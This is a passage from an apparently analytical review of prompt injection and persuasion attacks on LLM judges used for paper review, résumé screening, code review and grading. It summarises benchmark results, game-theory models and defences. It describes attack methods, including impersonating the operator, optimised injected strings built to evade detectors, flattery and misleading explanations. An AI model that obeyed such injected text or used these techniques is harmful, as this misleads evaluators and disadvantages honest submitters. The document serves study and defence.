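A paper or a detailed résumé can run to thousands of tokens, while many older injection tests used a few hundred at most. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests longer documents on four tasks. Three of them (reviewing a paper, screening a résumé and approving a code change) end in a verdict, and the fourth is summarising email. The benchmark uses 100 artificial documents for each task, along with real ones. The paper also reports how often a model gave the attacker's preferred verdict with nothing injected, which makes its results easier to interpret than most.

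GPT-4.1 judged 5% of the artificial résumés qualified when nobody had tampered with them. Ordinary injected commands raised that to between 18% and 29%. A message made to look like it came from the employer's staff raised it to 98%. In code review, the same kind of impersonation raised approvals from 27% to 86%, and in paper review it raised the share of top ratings from 1% to 79%.

Impersonation succeeded even though Sahoo and colleagues found that claims of outside endorsement often lowered a paper's score. This may be because the judge can discount praise as opinion, whereas a message that appears to come from the conference organisers looks like part of the judge's instructions. If so, a model that has learned to reject obvious commands may still be vulnerable to text that imitates its operator.

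Tests on artificial documents can exaggerate the danger. With a small open model as judge, impersonation succeeded on all the artificial résumés but only 42% of the real ones. But it succeeded on every real paper and code change, so the difference may have more to do with résumés than with real documents in general.

Longer inputs seem to weaken defended models more than undefended ones, which have little resistance to lose. Liu and colleagues tested models on an abstract, the abstract with two more sections, and a full paper. With only the abstract, the attack succeeded 92% of the time against an undefended model. Against MetaSecAlign 8B, a version of Llama trained to ignore injected instructions, it succeeded 0% of the time with the abstract, 2% with two sections added, and 78% with the full paper.

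That last figure appears to be a mistake. It equals the model's average over all four tasks, and the full-paper figure for every other defence in the comparison likewise equals that defence's average. For paper review alone, Liu and colleagues report elsewhere that the attack succeeded against MetaSecAlign 8B every time. Correcting the figure would make the effect of length even larger. Liu and colleagues suggest that a long document may dilute whatever signal the defence relies on, or that the position of the injected text matters, but their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

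### Strings that a computer finds

A person can write any of the instructions described so far by hand, but an attacker with enough access can use a computer to search for more effective text. In *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe JudgeDeceiver as the first attack of this kind on LLM judges. It searches for a string that makes a judge choose the attacker's answer from a list.

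The search needs a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. With those, the attacker can calculate how changes to the string would affect the probability of each possible verdict, keep the changes that help, and repeat. The attacker doesn't know the rival answers, so another language model writes stand-ins for them. In the notation used earlier, the attacker looks for the string d that maximises

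∏ᵢ P(the judge picks x + d | r, Yᵢ)

where Yᵢ is one invented set of rivals. Multiplying over many sets favours a string that wins against almost any competition, wherever the answer falls in the list. The search also penalises strings that look like gibberish, because some detectors search for improbable text.

The attack succeeded 90.8% of the time against Mistral-7B, a small open model, on a standard set of questions. A detector that looked for improbable passages missed 70% of the attacks on Llama-3-8B when set to flag fewer than 1% of honest answers.

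JudgeDeceiver assumes that the attacker knows which model is judging, has its weights, and knows its instructions. Shi and colleagues justify this partly by pointing to public leaderboards for AI models, whose organisers may publish their methods for transparency. A job applicant or a student rarely has any of this. Its search also produces a string for one question and answer, so a student couldn't prepare it before seeing the exam.

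Optimising the injected text may add little against a weak judge. In LongPIBench, Liu and colleagues compared optimised strings with handwritten impersonation on Llama-3.1-8B. Both succeeded every time on papers and résumés. In code review, optimisation succeeded 92% of the time and impersonation 87%, a gap too small to mean much with 100 documents. Optimised strings would matter more against models that resist handwritten ones, but neither study tried them on a commercial model.

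### Agent scores and the newest models

Developers usually publish a system card, a report on capabilities and safety tests, with a major new model. The prompt-injection scores in recent cards mostly come from tests of agents, models that can use tools such as a browser or an email account. An attack succeeds if the agent takes a forbidden action, such as sending someone a private file, so these tests don't measure whether an injected instruction can make a judge add two points to an essay's score.

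These tests also differ from agent tests in where they put the hostile text. Agent tests typically put it in a web page or a tool's output, which developers increasingly train models to distrust. Keuper's tests and those of Sahoo and colleagues put the submission in the user's message, which normally contains instructions the model should follow. Many evaluators probably do the same by pasting documents into a chat window.

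MetaSecAlign 8B shows that a model's score on an agent benchmark can be misleading. Liu and colleagues report that no attacks succeeded against it on AgentDojo, a well-known test of agents, but that attacks succeeded 78% of the time on average across their four long-document tasks. Document length seems to account for much of the difference. It can't be only that judging is harder to defend, because the same model resisted every attack when it judged an abstract. Liu and colleagues caution that their result may not apply to the larger version of MetaSecAlign, and it is an even weaker guide to how a much larger commercial model would behave.

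The newest model in any of these experiments is OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which Liu and colleagues tested with no added defence. Averaged over the four tasks, it produced the attacker's preferred result 8% of the time without an injection and 61% of the time when the injection impersonated an authority. One task, summarising email, involves no verdict, but even if the attack had succeeded on every email, its average success rate on the other three tasks would have been about 48%. GPT-5.6 was therefore far from safe as a judge of long documents, at least against this attack.

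None of these experiments covers the frontier models of late 2026. Those models may resist injection better, as GPT-5.4 did against a blunt command, but a good agent score doesn't prove that. An evaluator who wants to use such a model could repeat the paired test with its own rubric, its own full-length submissions and several different injections, then count how many marks rise and how many decisions change.

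## What happens when many competitors inject at once?

Most tests of prompt injection change one submission at a time, so they can't show how much an injection helps when rivals inject too. Baxi and colleagues tested both situations. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 each rank ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job, and varied how many of the ten contained an injected sentence.

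The résumés followed one template, and years of experience determined a candidate's quality. Weaker candidates had five years, the minimum for the job, and stronger ones had ten. Some pools had ten equal candidates, and others had five weaker and five stronger ones. The injected sentence either praised the candidate or told the model to rank the candidate first. Baxi and colleagues shuffled the résumés in every round, and ran 100 rounds when one candidate injected and 30 when several did.

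They measured rank gain, which is the number of places a résumé rises compared with a ranking in which nobody injects, and success rate, which is the share of trials in which it rises at all.

### One injector among ten

| Pool | Who injects | Model | Praise: places gained (success rate) | Instruction: places gained (success rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Anyone | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.16 (86.2%) | 4.09 (85.4%) |
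| Equal | Anyone | GPT-4o-mini | 0.64 (7.4%) | 2.36 (59.7%) |
| Mixed | A stronger candidate | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.46 (59.2%) | 1.96 (79.0%) |
| Mixed | A weaker candidate | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.04 (41.0%) | 6.50 (93.2%) |
| Mixed | A stronger candidate | GPT-4o-mini | 0.11 (13.6%) | 1.03 (49.0%) |
| Mixed | A weaker candidate | GPT-4o-mini | −0.04 (6.8%) | 2.64 (45.6%) |

In a pool of ten equal candidates, the average starting place is 5.5, and the candidate already in first can't rise. A lone injector can therefore gain at most 4.5 places on average and succeed at most 90% of the time. Results with DeepSeek-V3.2 came close to both limits, so the model must have ranked almost every injected résumé at or near the top. Injecting a sentence of plain praise worked as well as injecting a command.

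GPT-4o-mini mostly ignored the praise, but its two figures for praise in the equal pool are hard to reconcile, and one may be a mistake. If only 7.4% of résumés rose, an average gain of 0.64 places means that those résumés rose by at least 8.6 places on average, and the most any résumé can rise is nine.

In the mixed pools, the instruction had its largest effect under DeepSeek-V3.2, where it moved weaker candidates up 6.5 places on average. Baxi and colleagues conclude that differences in quality weaken injection on average, though weaker candidates can "occasionally" outrank stronger ones. "Occasionally" is much too mild for this result. The five weaker candidates can't average worse than eighth place before anyone injects, so a gain of 6.5 places gives the injector an average rank of 1.5 or better. By adding one sentence, a candidate with half the experience usually beat all or nearly all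 of the stronger ones.

The stronger candidates gained less because they had less room to rise. If they normally fill the top five places, they start third on average and can gain at most two places on average. Under DeepSeek-V3.2, the instruction moved them up 1.96 places.

Baxi and colleagues also write that, under DeepSeek-V3.2, stronger candidates keep higher success rates. That is true for praise (59.2% for stronger candidates against 41.0% for weaker ones), but their table shows the reverse for the instruction (79.0% against 93.2%). The ceiling also affects this comparison, because a group that already holds the top five places can't succeed more than 80% of the time.

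### An idealised contest

A simple model helps separate what an injector gains from what her rivals lose. In it, N equal candidates compete, and the judge ranks everyone who injects above everyone who doesn't, ordering each group at random. This is idealised, but DeepSeek-V3.2 came close to it when one candidate injected.

If nobody injects, each candidate's average place is (N + 1)/2. If k candidates inject, they share the top k places, so their average place is (k + 1)/2. Each injector has therefore gained

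(N + 1)/2 − (k + 1)/2 = (N − k)/2

places. The abstainers share the remaining places, and each loses k/2. With ten candidates, a lone injector gains 4.5 places, eight injectors gain one place each, and ten gain nothing.

It would be easy to conclude that injecting becomes pointless once most people do it. But a candidate deciding whether to inject can't choose a world in which nobody does. She has to take her rivals' choices as given. If k of them inject and she abstains, her average place is (N + k + 1)/2. If she joins them, it is (k + 2)/2. Joining gains her

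(N + k + 1)/2 − (k + 2)/2 = (N − 1)/2

places, and k has dropped out. With ten candidates she always gains 4.5 places by injecting, whether none of her rivals inject or all nine do. The first injector moves from the middle to the top, and the last moves from the bottom back to the middle.

Employers care more about who gets an interview than about average places. The same model gives these results for ten candidates and three interviews:

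| Rivals who inject | Average place if she abstains | Average place if she injects | Interview chance if she abstains | Interview chance if she injects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 1 | 30% | 100% |
| 2 | 6.5 | 2 | 12.5% | 100% |
| 5 | 8 | 3.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 9 | 10 | 5.5 | 0% | 30% |

When every candidate injects, each has a 30% chance of an interview, the same as if nobody had. They have all made an effort and risked a penalty for nothing, yet anyone who stops while the others continue loses her chance altogether. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each candidate does better by injecting whatever the others do, but they all end up worse off than if nobody had.

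Real hiring is far from that point. At the rate Zhang and colleagues found, about five of 500 applicants would inject. If all five injections worked as in the model and the employer interviewed ten people, the injectors would take five of the interviews. An honest applicant's chance of an interview would fall from 2% to about 1%, even though honest applicants would drop only 2.5 places on average.

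### Unequal candidates and repeated contests

Competition doesn't have to change a ranking if everyone responds to it in the same way. Liu and colleagues prove a result they call rank preservation for contests in which applicants raise their scores through effort. A stronger applicant always finds it worthwhile to score at least as high as a weaker one. So in equilibrium, when nobody can do better by changing her own effort, applicants have worked harder but everyone has the same chance of admission as before.

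The proof relies on effort being equally burdensome for all applicants and on skill multiplying its results. Injection fits neither condition well. Some people would refuse to inject whatever they stood to gain, and a weak candidate can add the same sentence as a strong one and benefit as much from it. A judge might go back to ranking candidates by quality if everybody injected, but while only some do, it ranks them partly by their willingness to cheat. Unlike an injected sentence, honest effort can also have some value in itself, as when a student learns more while trying to raise a test score.

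Rivals who meet repeatedly can sometimes cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, because each fears that the others will retaliate if it defects. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) models the manipulation of AI search results as a repeated game of this kind. Whether rivals keep holding back depends on the cost of attacking, how much they value the future, and how badly attacks degrade the market. Hu finds that making attacks less likely to succeed doesn't always strengthen restraint, and that capping their success rate can leave the incentive to manipulate almost unchanged. This may be because a cap also weakens retaliation.

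Job applicants can't easily restrain one another like this, because they rarely meet the same rivals twice and can't see who injected. Retaliation is also a weak threat in a fixed ranking. If everyone injects, each applicant's average place stays the same, and the only harm is the added effort and risk. Lawyers who regularly face each other in the same court have a better chance, since they can read each other's filings.

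### How far the advantage collapses

Baxi and colleagues tested what happens when several equal candidates inject at once. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, each injector's rank gain shrank towards zero as the number of injectors grew, and the success rate approached zero once about 80% of the résumés contained the injected sentence. With GPT-4o-mini, the benefit of injecting an instruction declined in the same way, while injecting praise helped little however many candidates did it. The results appear only in graphs, without exact figures for each number of injectors.

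Some of this decline is arithmetic. The ranks of ten candidates always add up to 55, so if all ten inject, their average gain must be zero however the judge behaves. A small gain with eight injectors is also unsurprising, because the average gain in the idealised model is only one place.

The success rate is harder to explain. Suppose the judge puts eight injectors on top and orders them at random. The chance that one of them beats her original place is

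1 − (k + 1)/2N = 1 − 9/20 = 55%.

If the judge instead keeps the injectors in their original order, each one rises whenever at least one of the two abstainers originally ranked above her, which happens two-thirds of the time. Neither figure is close to zero, so the reported collapse is much steeper than the model predicts.

Results from the mixed pools were similar. Baxi and colleagues let either the stronger or the weaker group inject, up to all five of its members. Gains from praise fell rapidly towards zero as more of the group injected. This wasn't inevitable for the weaker group, because all five could still have gained five places each by overtaking the five stronger candidates. The instruction gave weaker candidates a larger initial gain, but this also declined.

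A likely explanation is that the judge gives less weight to a sentence that appears in several résumés. All ten résumés are in one prompt, so a repeated sentence may look like part of a template. If so, the model's central assumption fails when many people inject, and others could have less incentive to join them.

Whether it does shrink depends on how much the abstainers lose. Write g(k) for the average gain when k candidates inject. Every place an injector gains is a place an abstainer loses, so each abstainer loses k · g(k)/(N − k). A candidate with k injecting rivals therefore gains

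g(k + 1) + k · g(k)/(N − k)

places by joining them. If nine rivals inject, the first term is zero, because everyone would then be injecting, and the second is 9 · g(9). In the idealised model g(9) is half a place, which gives the last abstainer 4.5 places. If g(9) were 0.05, she would gain less than half a place. On a graph whose axis spans more than ten places, both values of g(9) would look close to zero.

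The published results therefore can't show whether candidates still have an incentive to inject when nearly everyone does. But a lone injector gained a great deal under DeepSeek-V3.2, and that matters more at today's rates of injection. Baxi and colleagues didn't study the effect on candidates who don't inject, but they stored the raw rankings of all ten candidates, so others could calculate it. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a 2026 survey of attempts to influence AI search, recommends measuring this kind of effect by treating 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the documents and estimating the effect on untreated documents as well as treated ones.

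### Competing for an AI search engine

*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) comes closer to testing the dilemma. The researchers created web pages for four competing products, varied how many of the pages contained an attack, and asked two AI search assistants to recommend a product. However many rivals were attacking, a product did better if its own page contained an attack. But when all four attacked, every product did worse than when none did.

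The competitors could lose as a group because a search assistant doesn't have to recommend anything. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, often refused to recommend any product when there were several attacks. An employer who ranks ten applicants will normally still interview somebody, so injection there mostly changes who gets an interview. The experiment used models from 2024 and dummy pages that the researchers controlled, so it is better evidence that the dilemma can occur than of how current models behave.

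Ordinary promotion can lose its advantage in the same way. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested honest rewriting, such as clearer structure or a summary at the top of a product page. The best method moved a shop product up by about a third of a place when one seller used it, and the gain fell steadily towards zero as the number of sellers using it rose to ten. Most of the other methods hardly worked even for a single seller.

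### When everyone can pass

When the evaluator judges each submission alone against a fixed standard, an injection works equally well however many other people use one. Suppose 60 students on a course deserve to fail, and an injection lets half of those who use it pass. If six of them inject, three pass wrongly, and if all 60 inject, 30 do.

GPT-5-mini could accept every injected paper in Keuper's experiment because it reviewed each one separately, so the papers couldn't reduce each other's advantage.

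Honest submitters are under less pressure in a pass-or-fail test. A student who deserves to pass will pass whatever her classmates do, so she has no reason to inject in self-defence. In a competition she does have a reason, and injecting becomes easier to justify the more she believes her rivals are doing it. A rumour that everybody cheats could therefore spread injection more easily among job applicants than among test-takers.

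However, evaluators may raise a fixed standard to keep the number of passes steady. A conference with room for 250 papers can't accept 1,000, however good their ratings, and a teacher may raise the pass mark if the whole class gets full marks. Once the standard rises, submitters are competing for places again, and an honest one can lose out. If the evaluator leaves the standard alone, a pass gradually stops being informative, and employers or universities will look for something else to rank people by.

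### When the evaluator plans for gaming

Strategic classification is a general theory in computer science of how people adapt to the rule that judges them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out its standard form as a game with two moves. The evaluator first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting submissions. The submitter sees the rule and may change the original submission x into another, y, at a cost c(x, y). The evaluator wants the decision to match what x deserved.

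Hardt and colleagues score acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1, so acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection. A submitter whom the rule would reject looks for the y with the lowest c(x, y) that the rule would accept, and switches to it if c(x, y) < 2.

In their example, a school discovers that children from homes with many books do better, and parents can respond by buying books. Suppose the school wants families who own more than 100 books, and a place is worth the cost of buying up to 50. If the school announces a cut-off of 100, families with just over 50 will buy enough to get in. If it announces 150, only families that started with more than 100 will find it worth reaching the cut-off. The school then gets the families it wants, although some of them have to buy books they don't need. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, an evaluator can learn a nearly optimal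 rule of this kind from examples.

Raising the standard works with books because books cost money and a family with fewer books has to buy more of them. But adding a sentence to a document takes almost no effort, and it is as easy for a weak candidate as for a strong one. If the same sentence gets any submission accepted even under a higher standard, raising the standard achieves nothing. Whenever every submitter can produce some acceptable text with less effort than acceptance is worth, a rule ends up either accepting everybody or rejecting everybody. If 20% of submissions deserve to pass, rejecting them all is right 80% of the time, but then there is no reason to review them.

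Much of the theory still applies to text. The evaluator moves first, by choosing a model and a rubric, and wants a verdict on the honest submission. The theory can also distinguish gaming from improvement. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) separates changes that make a person better qualified from changes that only raise the score. An injected instruction always belongs to the second group.

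The assumption that the evaluator knows the cost of gaming fits much less well. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) relaxes this assumption by having the evaluator prepare for a range of costs, which may depend on the rule the evaluator chooses. That helps when the cost is high but unknown. Most of the cost of injecting text is the effort of finding wording that works, so it can drop to almost nothing as soon as somebody publishes a good example. A credible penalty would add to the cost if somebody catches the injection.

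Submitters don't usually know the rule either, but they may not need to. Xie and colleagues simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, including hiring and loans, who followed advice from OpenAI models that hadn't seen the decision rule. On average, their scores rose about as much as the theory predicts for people who know the rule. But they were choosing how much effort to put into things like education or the number of credit cards they held, where it's fairly obvious what an evaluator wants, and it is harder to guess which sentence will fool an unknown judge.

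An evaluator can face a difficult problem even with a well-known rule and a simple measure of the effort people need to adapt. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) shows that an evaluator may be able to learn a good rule from a reasonable number of examples when people don't adapt, but not when they do.

The theory's largest error about injection is probably its assumption that people game the rule whenever they would benefit, since so few real résumés contain hidden text. The bleak result about accepting everyone or no one describes what could happen if scruples, fear and ignorance no longer held anyone back.

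A milder version, which required no cheating, has already happened with cover letters. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the jobs platform Freelancer.com after it gave some workers an AI tool for writing them. Workers with access to the tool submitted letters that matched the job posts more closely. A close match had been a sign of a promising worker, but after the tool arrived, its correlation with getting a callback fell by 52%. Employers noticed quickly and paid more attention to work histories instead. An LLM judge with a fixed prompt won't change its criteria unless somebody rewrites the prompt or replaces the model.

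## Is a judge safe once it ignores every instruction in a submission?

A judge that ignores every instruction is still not safe, because a submission can improve its verdict without containing any. Most of the hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found in résumés contained no instructions. Invented experience could also still improve the verdict, as could prose in a style that the model favours.

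### Protecting actions and protecting verdicts

Some of the strongest defences against prompt injection limit what a model can do after it reads hostile text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an AI agent on this principle. In one example, a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to his boss. Before it opens the calendar, the assistant writes a short program that reads the day's entries, has another model format them, and sends the result to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, because the program already fixes both.

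CaMeL, a framework that Edoardo Debenedetti and others published in 2025, works this way. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, including Debenedetti, acknowledge that the design can't stop a hostile entry from changing what the email says.

That may be an acceptable risk for an email assistant, since the boss gets a false schedule but the attacker can't redirect the message. For an LLM judge, however, this design leaves the verdict exposed. Suppose a program reads an essay, asks a model for a grade and records the answer. An injection in the essay can turn a fail into a pass without changing any of those steps.

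Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also apply their designs to résumé screening. They suggest giving each résumé to a separate model, which either scores it or fills in a fixed form with entries such as years of experience. Another program then sorts the results. An instruction to rank one candidate above the rest, like the one Baxi and colleagues tested, would be less effective because the model would never see the other résumés. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concede that "malicious resumes can still boost their ranking".

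They add that an applicant could get the same boost by sending a particularly good-looking résumé. This is reassuring for a security engineer, because the attacker gains nothing that an ordinary submission couldn't, but an employer has less reason to be reassured. An applicant with two years' experience couldn't honestly have sent the résumé of someone with ten, and when applicants are ranked, the boost still hurts the others.

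### What the verdict should depend on

In the notation used earlier, the verdict is V = J(r, x), where r is the rubric and x is the submission. An email assistant can choose its actions from the user's request alone, so its designer can prevent hostile text from affecting those actions. If a judge's verdict did not depend on x, every submission would get the same verdict.

The evaluator wants a judge that responds to merit and ignores everything else. If M(x) is the merit of a submission under the rubric, then the judge should satisfy

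J(r, x) = J(r, x′) whenever M(x) = M(x′)

and V should rise when M rises. To build such a judge, or even to test one, the evaluator has to know which changes to a submission alter M. Some changes are easy to classify. Correcting a step in a proof improves it, and praising the grader doesn't. Clear prose is harder. An English teacher may be grading it, a recruiter filling a warehouse job probably shouldn't care about it, and in a research paper it may be a sign of careful thinking. A developer can't settle this for everyone by training a model to resist injection, because the answer depends on r.

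Résumés are harder still, because the judge has to assess what an applicant has done and sees only what the applicant claims. Suppose two applicants submit identical résumés claiming five years' experience, and one of them is lying. Since the submission x is the same, the judge's output J(r, x) is the same, however capable the model. An employer can tell the two apart only by using something outside the submission, such as a reference or a work test.

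Al Masoud and colleagues describe agreement with human ratings as a common way to evaluate LLM judges, but this check can miss all these problems. On honest submissions, a judge can agree with people by relying on features that tend to accompany merit, such as a confident tone or a tidy structure. It will look accurate until submitters learn to produce those features without the merit, as happened with AI-written cover letters on Freelancer.com.

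### Persuasive language in wrong answers

Mathematics is a good test of whether a judge responds only to merit, because persuasive language doesn't change whether a solution is correct. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, took up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors. They asked 14 models to score the solutions from 0 to 5, then to score them again with persuasive language added. The additions used seven techniques, including flattery, appeals to pity and claims that an expert had approved the solution, but none instructed the judge to give a particular score.

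According to the abstract, persuasion inflated scores by up to 8% on average. Among the four judges with detailed results in the main text, the largest single rise was 8%, for GPT-3.5-turbo on a benchmark of just 40 questions. Its average score rose from 3.88 to 4.19, or about 6% of the whole scale. The command in the Estonian essay trial produced a gain of about 24% of the scale. The judges and tasks differ, but this kind of persuasion looks much weaker than a command that works.

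It was also unreliable. Hwang and colleagues found that across those four judges and six benchmarks, flattery raised the average score in 16 of 24 cases and pity in only seven. The most reliable techniques were stressing the effort behind the solution (23 cases) and claiming that the judge had approved similar reasoning before (22 cases).

Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge was vulnerable, but this is true only in a weak sense. The scores GPT-4o gave fell in 28 of 42 combinations of technique and benchmark, and the average change was slightly negative. However, a submitter wouldn't pick a technique at random, and the two most dependable ones raised GPT-4o's scores in nine of 12 cases. Combining techniques can also raise scores further. On one benchmark, a pair of them raised the scores given by Qwen 2.5 14B, a mid-sized open model, by 10.6%, while no single technique raised them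 by more than 3.4%.

Telling that model to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of some techniques but not others. Asking it to reason before scoring tended to strengthen the effect, because the persuasive claims became part of its reasoning.

The scores without any persuasion are at least as worrying. Wrong solutions averaged between 2.6 and 4.4 out of 5, depending on the judge and the benchmark. Some probably deserved partial credit, since a solution can be sound apart from one arithmetic slip. But if a judge gives a wrong solution 4.4 out of 5, its failure to mark down errors is a bigger problem than its susceptibility to flattery.

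### Explanations that only sound right

A submitter may not need persuasive language to mislead a judge. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that can read both images and text. Each model had to judge whether a proposed answer to a question about a picture, such as a chart or medical scan, was correct. The main test used 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones. The researchers varied only the explanation that came with each answer.

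| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| A plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Even without explanations, the judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Adding a plain explanation lowered their rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, and adding a persuasive argument lowered it by 12.5.

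Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from its general willingness to say yes. Let W be the share of wrong answers a judge rejects and C the share of correct answers it rejects. The function z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. Then

d′ = z(W) − z(C)

measures how well the judge tells the two apart, and

c = ½[z(W) + z(C)]

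measures how strict it is. With the average rates in the table, a plain explanation moves d′ from 0.54 to 0.61 and c from −0.46 to −0.84. The judge-by-judge averages in the paper show the same pattern, and the small rise in d′ could be chance. Explanations made the judges more lenient without clearly making them better or worse at telling right from wrong.

If every submission came with an equally plausible explanation, an evaluator could correct for this by setting a higher bar. That is harder when only some submitters write one, or when some write much better ones than others. An evaluator wouldn't see the problem in overall accuracy, which fell by less than 2 points because the judges also accepted more of the correct answers.

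The persuasive arguments drew on 41 techniques, and three language models rated how much rhetoric each argument contained. The ratings did not correlate with how much the arguments reduced the rejection of wrong answers. Threats had the highest rating and a dense presentation of information the lowest, but their effects were similar (15.2 and 14.4 points). All the average ratings fell between about 1.8 and 3 on a five-point scale, so the result is weak evidence about extreme rhetoric. But it suggests that screening submissions for a manipulative tone would miss a calm explanation that is wrong.

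The explanation had to support the answer to have this effect. Generic filler made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from another question made them much stricter. These controls also matter for Hwang and colleagues' results. They compared persuasive solutions with bare ones, and a model might react to any added text.

Judges don't accept persuasive arguments for wrong answers only because they don't know the right ones. On a separate set of easy questions, the judges answered 93.2% correctly themselves, but persuasive arguments still reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

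Two judges did better with explanations in the main test. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 67.7% of wrong answers when given a plain explanation, up from 61.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rejected 38.5%, up from 28.1%. The eight open models lost about 20 points on average. So the weakness isn't inevitable, although explanations did mislead Luna on another set of pictures. These tests also gave the judge an image to check the explanation against, which a model reading a résumé doesn't have.

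### A preference for AI-written text

A judge can also favour a style, which has less to do with whether an answer is right than an explanation does. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, used 2,245 résumés that people had written before LLMs were in common use. They had several models write a new opening summary for each résumé from the rest of its contents, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the human one. The judge saw only the two summaries, not the work history.

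After adjusting for measures of writing quality, Xu and colleagues report a bias of 67% to 82% among the larger models. The bias is the chance that a model chooses its own summary minus the chance that it chooses the human one, so GPT-4o, at 82%, would choose its own about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. The adjustment used features such as length, tone and word choice, which can't capture everything that makes a summary good. Xu and colleagues also asked people to compare some of the summaries. The three models they checked this way still chose their own summaries when people had preferred the human ones, but only three people judged each pairing of sources.

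Most judges still preferred their own version when they had only polished the human summary, though the effect was generally smaller. This kind of polishing is closer to what many honest applicants do.

"Self-preference" may not be the best name for this effect, since GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own, with a gap of 39 percentage points before any adjustment for quality. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), a later and broader test, found that judges broadly agree on which models write the best applications. Models that people run on their own computers do worse, and self-preference adds a boost near the top of the ranking. An applicant might therefore benefit from using a widely favoured model even without knowing which one the employer uses.

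Xu and colleagues simulated the effect on hiring in 24 occupations. A model picked four résumés from a pool of ten, made up of a human-written and an AI-written version for each of five candidates. The AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. If the 60% is a ratio, about 49% of the AI versions and 31% of the human ones were shortlisted. But Xu and colleagues also use "more likely" for gaps in percentage points, and if the 60% is such a gap, the difference would be much larger. Real applicants also differ in ability, so style would probably matter less.

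Telling the judge to disregard who wrote the summary cut GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 79% to 30%. Letting two much smaller models vote alongside GPT-4o cut the bias from 82% to 30%, but two voters choosing at random would have cut it to 41%. If GPT-4o chooses its own summary with probability p, a panel with two random voters chooses it with probability ¼ + p/2, which halves the gap. Random votes would also make the panel less sensitive to merit, and the reported figures would not show this because they measure only bias.

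An experiment at the law firm Addleshaw Goddard shows how hard it is in practice to tell why an AI judge prefers some applications. Clark reports in *What if the HR department's AI prefers resumes written by AI?* that the firm received 178 applications for an IT job. Staff narrowed them to about a dozen, then compared their favourites with those of an AI agent. The agent favoured glossy applications that claimed exceptional achievements in record time, or big projects despite little experience. It may have preferred AI-written prose, or it may have accepted the claims as true. The firm's head of HR also suggested that, because the job required skill with AI, the agent may have counted signs of AI use as evidence of that skill. That would be a defensible reading of the rubric. Nobody knows which list was better, because the firm couldn't hire everyone and compare.

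### Where advocacy ends and attack begins

Every submitter tries to influence the judge, and evaluators expect them to. A rule against manipulation therefore has to separate some kinds of influence from others. Concealment from human readers, falsehood and address to the machine are plausible tests, but they give different answers in four simple cases:

| Case | Concealed? | False? | Addressed to the machine? |
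|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant hides a list of skills she really has | Yes | No | In purpose |
| An applicant openly lists skills she lacks | No | Yes | No |
| A student openly flatters the AI grader | No | Usually not | Yes |
| An applicant has a truthful résumé rewritten to suit the employer's model | No | No | In purpose |

Concealment is the easiest test to apply, because an evaluator can compare what a person sees with what the model receives, without proving that a claim is false or that the applicant meant to cheat. Recruiters can't ask about text they can't see, and this comparison also reveals a hidden command however politely the applicant words it.

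The argument against banning hidden text is that an applicant may hide a list of skills she really has. If the judge overlooked her without the list, adding it may make the verdict more accurate. The difference J(r, x + d) − J(r, x), used earlier to measure an unearned gain, doesn't measure one here because d is real evidence. But she still gains an advantage over equally skilled rivals who kept their résumés to a length that people would read, so a ban is reasonable. She deserves a lighter penalty than someone who hides a lie. The ban would also need exceptions for innocent hidden text, such as image descriptions for blind readers, and it wouldn't address the other three cases.

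A test of falsehood addresses the harm more directly, because the evaluator relies on something untrue. It is also familiar, since employers already penalise applicants who lie to human recruiters, and they don't need a new definition of fraud just because a model reads the lie first. Of the three tests, only this one catches an applicant who openly lists invented skills.

But the judge usually can't detect a lie from the text alone, and there is no sharp line between exaggeration and lying. A more basic problem is that a rule banning only falsehoods would allow instruction injection, because a command to recommend an applicant is neither true nor false. The rule would ban some persuasion, such as an invented endorsement by a mathematics expert, but it would allow most flattery.

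Checking whether text is addressed to the machine fills that gap. Text that makes sense only as an appeal to a model is rarely evidence of merit, and an evaluator can object to it even when it is visible and true. This check matters most in a fully automatic system, where there is no human reader to hide a command from.

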